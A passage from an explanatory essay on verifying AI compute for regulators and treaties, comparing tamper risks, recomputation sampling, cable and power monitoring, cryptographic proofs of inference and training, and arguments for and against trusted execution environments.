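| The operator could tamper with the chip | The cloud company's guards help, as would better chips | A law can provide for inspectors and seals | They need a treaty that allows resident inspectors or cameras |
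| The measurement or software could be faulty | Money and engineering | Money and engineering | Money and engineering, plus access to each other's software |
| The operator could hide computation | This rarely matters | A law can require chip registers and allow searches | They need a treaty that allows chip tracking and inspections |

For a cloud customer, trust in the manufacturer is not the central weakness. Problems like those in the WhatsApp audit are more likely, and engineers can fix most of them.

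For a domestic regulator, hidden computation and tampering are greater risks than reliance on the manufacturer. Legislators can give it the powers to address both, so in practice it is limited mainly by how many inspectors they will fund. A European regulator would still rely on American manufacturers even if it had more inspectors.

Gloria Z is right about attestation between rival states. A Chinese auditor who can't rule out a forged key can't rely on any report from an American machine, however good the software is. But a state could also cheat without tampering with its attested machines, by training somewhere else. Trust in the manufacturer is therefore the central weakness of attestation reports, but not necessarily of a treaty. How much it matters to a treaty depends on whether inspectors can get good enough evidence without the manufacturer's keys.

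### Running a sample of the work again

An auditor could check a company's claim about a calculation by repeating it. In the plan by Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI that also appeared as the forum post, this happens in four steps:

1. A device on the cable leaving a group of servers hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the auditor. The company keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it.
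2. The auditor later picks some hashes at random. The company has to produce data that matches them, along with a record of the model and settings it used.
3. The data goes into a sealed environment in the company's own building. This contains at least three small clusters of computers, one trusted by the company, one by the auditor and one by a third party. Each cluster runs the calculation again.
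4. If the clusters agree, a very short result leaves the building. If they disagree, an investigation starts.

The hashes stop the company from rewriting its records after it learns which ones the auditor wants. The company's model and its users' conversations stay on its premises.

The clusters can even use GPUs that the auditor distrusts. A small, simple device that the auditor does trust gives the GPU the inputs but not the company's claimed answer, then compares the GPU's answer with the claimed one. This prevents a compromised GPU from just repeating the claimed answer.

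Chips that add numbers in different orders round them differently, so Cankaya proposes recording everything that determines the order: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the company divided the work between chips, and how many requests it processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so the extra record is one number for each step. Cankaya has reproduced a GPU's rounding exactly in software for a small model, Qwen3 4B, though the program is not yet efficient.

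The sample can be small. As with picking chips to dissect, 300 random checks give the auditor a 95% chance of catching a company that falsifies 1% of its records. Catching one that falsifies 0.1% with the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. These numbers don't grow with the size of the data centre, so the computing would cost little. The sealed environments, guards and cable devices would cost much more. Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

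Recomputation replaces trust in one manufacturer with trust in several things. Each side must trust its own simple chips, and both must inspect the parts that split and direct the light in the cables. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Guards or cameras must also watch the equipment. Nobody has yet built the complete system.

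A failed check would not prove that anyone cheated, because a software bug or a cosmic ray could also change a result. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate. A more basic limit is that a sample of the company's records can't include work that left no record.

### Watching the cables and the power meter

The cable devices are one way to find unrecorded work. If the company has to explain all the traffic that leaves a group of servers, anything it can't explain is a reason to investigate. Stock exchanges already use similar equipment to copy and timestamp their network traffic to satisfy regulators. Deutsche Börse used 60 such devices in Frankfurt.

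For models that answer users, Cankaya would put a few hundred AI chips behind each monitored cable. The secret training run in the earlier example needs only a hundred GPUs, so it would fit inside one of these groups. Its heaviest traffic would then pass between servers in the group and never reach the monitoring device. The auditor could monitor the internal links too, but they carry far more data, and engineers have yet to establish whether devices can tap them quickly and cheaply.

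The company would still have to get the finished model out. It might try to send the data past the device by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks auditors could hold such leaks below a few kilobits a second with filters, shielding and jamming. At one kilobit a second, a 100-gigabyte model would take

8 × 10¹¹ bits ÷ 1,000 bits a second = 8 × 10⁸ seconds

or about 25 years. But the same leak could carry 125 characters of text a second, which is faster than anyone reads. A company that kept the model inside and used it there could still get useful answers out.

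Auditors could also test what is in the servers' memory. They would fill it with random data, then ask for pieces of it without warning. A server that had secretly made room for another model would have to fetch some of those pieces from elsewhere. Reading local memory takes roughly 100 billionths of a second, while fetching data from another server takes 10 to 20 times as long. The auditors would need an accurate clock close to the server, but not the manufacturer's key.

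Filling a whole group's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its storage drives hours. The company would lose that computing time, but a secret training run would lose its progress unless someone had saved a copy elsewhere. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a device on the network can reliably tell one server's memory from another's.

Power meters are cheaper, because data centres already have them. Ansari reports that training BLOOM, a large open model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. If each GPU in the earlier example used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the hidden hundred would use 140 kilowatts, or 1% of the site's 14 megawatts. A good meter can detect a 1% difference, but the power used by ordinary work could easily vary by more than that. If the company claimed that the hidden GPUs were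 doing approved work, the total would look right, and the auditor would need to recompute that work to discover that it never happened.

According to Ansari, no published study measures how often power monitoring would mistake other computing for AI training, so an auditor can't say how suspicious an unusual reading is. Power and heat are probably more useful for finding undeclared data centres, whose heat can show up in infrared images. Inspectors would then have to go inside, and they might learn little from the chips because, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* puts it, "computations do not leave physical traces".

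The auditor has to trust the meters and their seals, but a meter is much simpler than a GPU, and the auditor can supply it.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A company could also prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. It first publishes a short commitment, similar to a hash, that fixes the model's weights. Software then expresses the whole calculation as equations and proves that they all hold, using random tests that a false calculation would almost certainly fail. A zero-knowledge version also keeps the weights secret.

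The auditor can check the proof on any computer it trusts, so it doesn't matter who made the chip that did the work. But Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported a smaller slowdown in November, with proving a calculation taking 41 to 50 times as long as doing it. A request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) to a model with 32 billion parameters took 92.5 seconds to prove on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. At that price, 3,000 proofs would cost $192.

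Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a company's secret weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that does hide the weights. It has handled a 400-billion-parameter model at about 111 tokens a second on one H100, but by default each proof checks only one token of the model's output.

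FlashProve's commitment can also support proofs for at most 688,127 batches. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial AI services without such a limit. The design needs about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 13 terabytes for a model of that size.

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exact results. This changes the model slightly. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. For two other models, scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics stayed within two percentage points of the originals' scores. A company would have to give its customers the whole-number version, since the proof doesn't apply to the original.

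Faster methods provide less assurance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM, an earlier system that took 388 seconds to prove one calculation by a 7-billion-parameter model. The new method commits to all the intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the model. The company must also reveal the weights on that path, which it might refuse to do for a secret model.

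Proving how a company trained a model is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds to prove the training operations it covers on 512 tokens, for models of up to 13 billion parameters. A large training run may use ten trillion tokens. Proving all of it at the slower rate would take

10¹³ ÷ 512 × 130.6 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹² seconds

or about 80,000 years on the same equipment. Training proofs would therefore have to rely on samples.

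Proving only a random sample of requests makes proofs practical for models in use. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a hypothetical company with 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. It generates proofs with a version of zkLLM that takes 803 seconds per proof. If the company set aside 100 GPUs, or 0.05% of its total, it could prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the requests broke the rule. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many GPUs for the same result, if proving times keep growing as they have for smaller models.

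That confidence applies only to the requests on the company's list. A proof doesn't show which chip did the work or what else the chip did. The auditor would still need cable devices, inspections or some other way to check that the list was complete.

### Should governance avoid TEEs altogether?

Cankaya thinks researchers should largely stop trying to make processors that rival states can both trust. Commercial manufacturers are unlikely to convince anyone that they can resist foreign governments, let alone their own. In Cankaya's account, three decades of work on nuclear inspections have produced electronics that both sides trust, but only by using extremely simple chips. Checks such as recomputation can be added to existing data centres without waiting years for a new generation of AI chips.

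This is a strong argument against making a treaty depend on attestation, but a weaker one against using TEEs at all. TEEs are already on sale, while the alternative is a draft with many open engineering questions. A TEE can also apply a rule to every request, whereas the sample of 11,000 proofs covers about one request in 1.6 million. If an auditor used both, a cheat would have to forge the attestation reports and produce records that hold up when the computation is run again. The danger is that governments will pay for fewer inspections because the reports look good. Gloria Z says an attacker should first look for checks that people have stopped doing carefully.

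Other critics reject TEEs because companies have used the same kind of technology to enforce copy protection and to control which software people can run on their own devices. These critics expect governments to do something similar, starting with a narrow safety check and gradually extending it into surveillance. Making the hardware easier to audit would not reassure them, because a chip that works exactly as specified would enforce a bad rule as reliably as a good one.

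Gloria Z replies that TEEs can reduce surveillance. A rule can require every request to pass through a safety filter without letting the company or the government read the conversation, and outsiders can check that the software keeps the conversation private. They could use the same method to check that a government isn't misusing AI to watch people. This is a good answer to the claim that monitoring AI requires reading users' messages, but it leaves open who would approve the software and what would stop a later government from approving a version that reads the messages.
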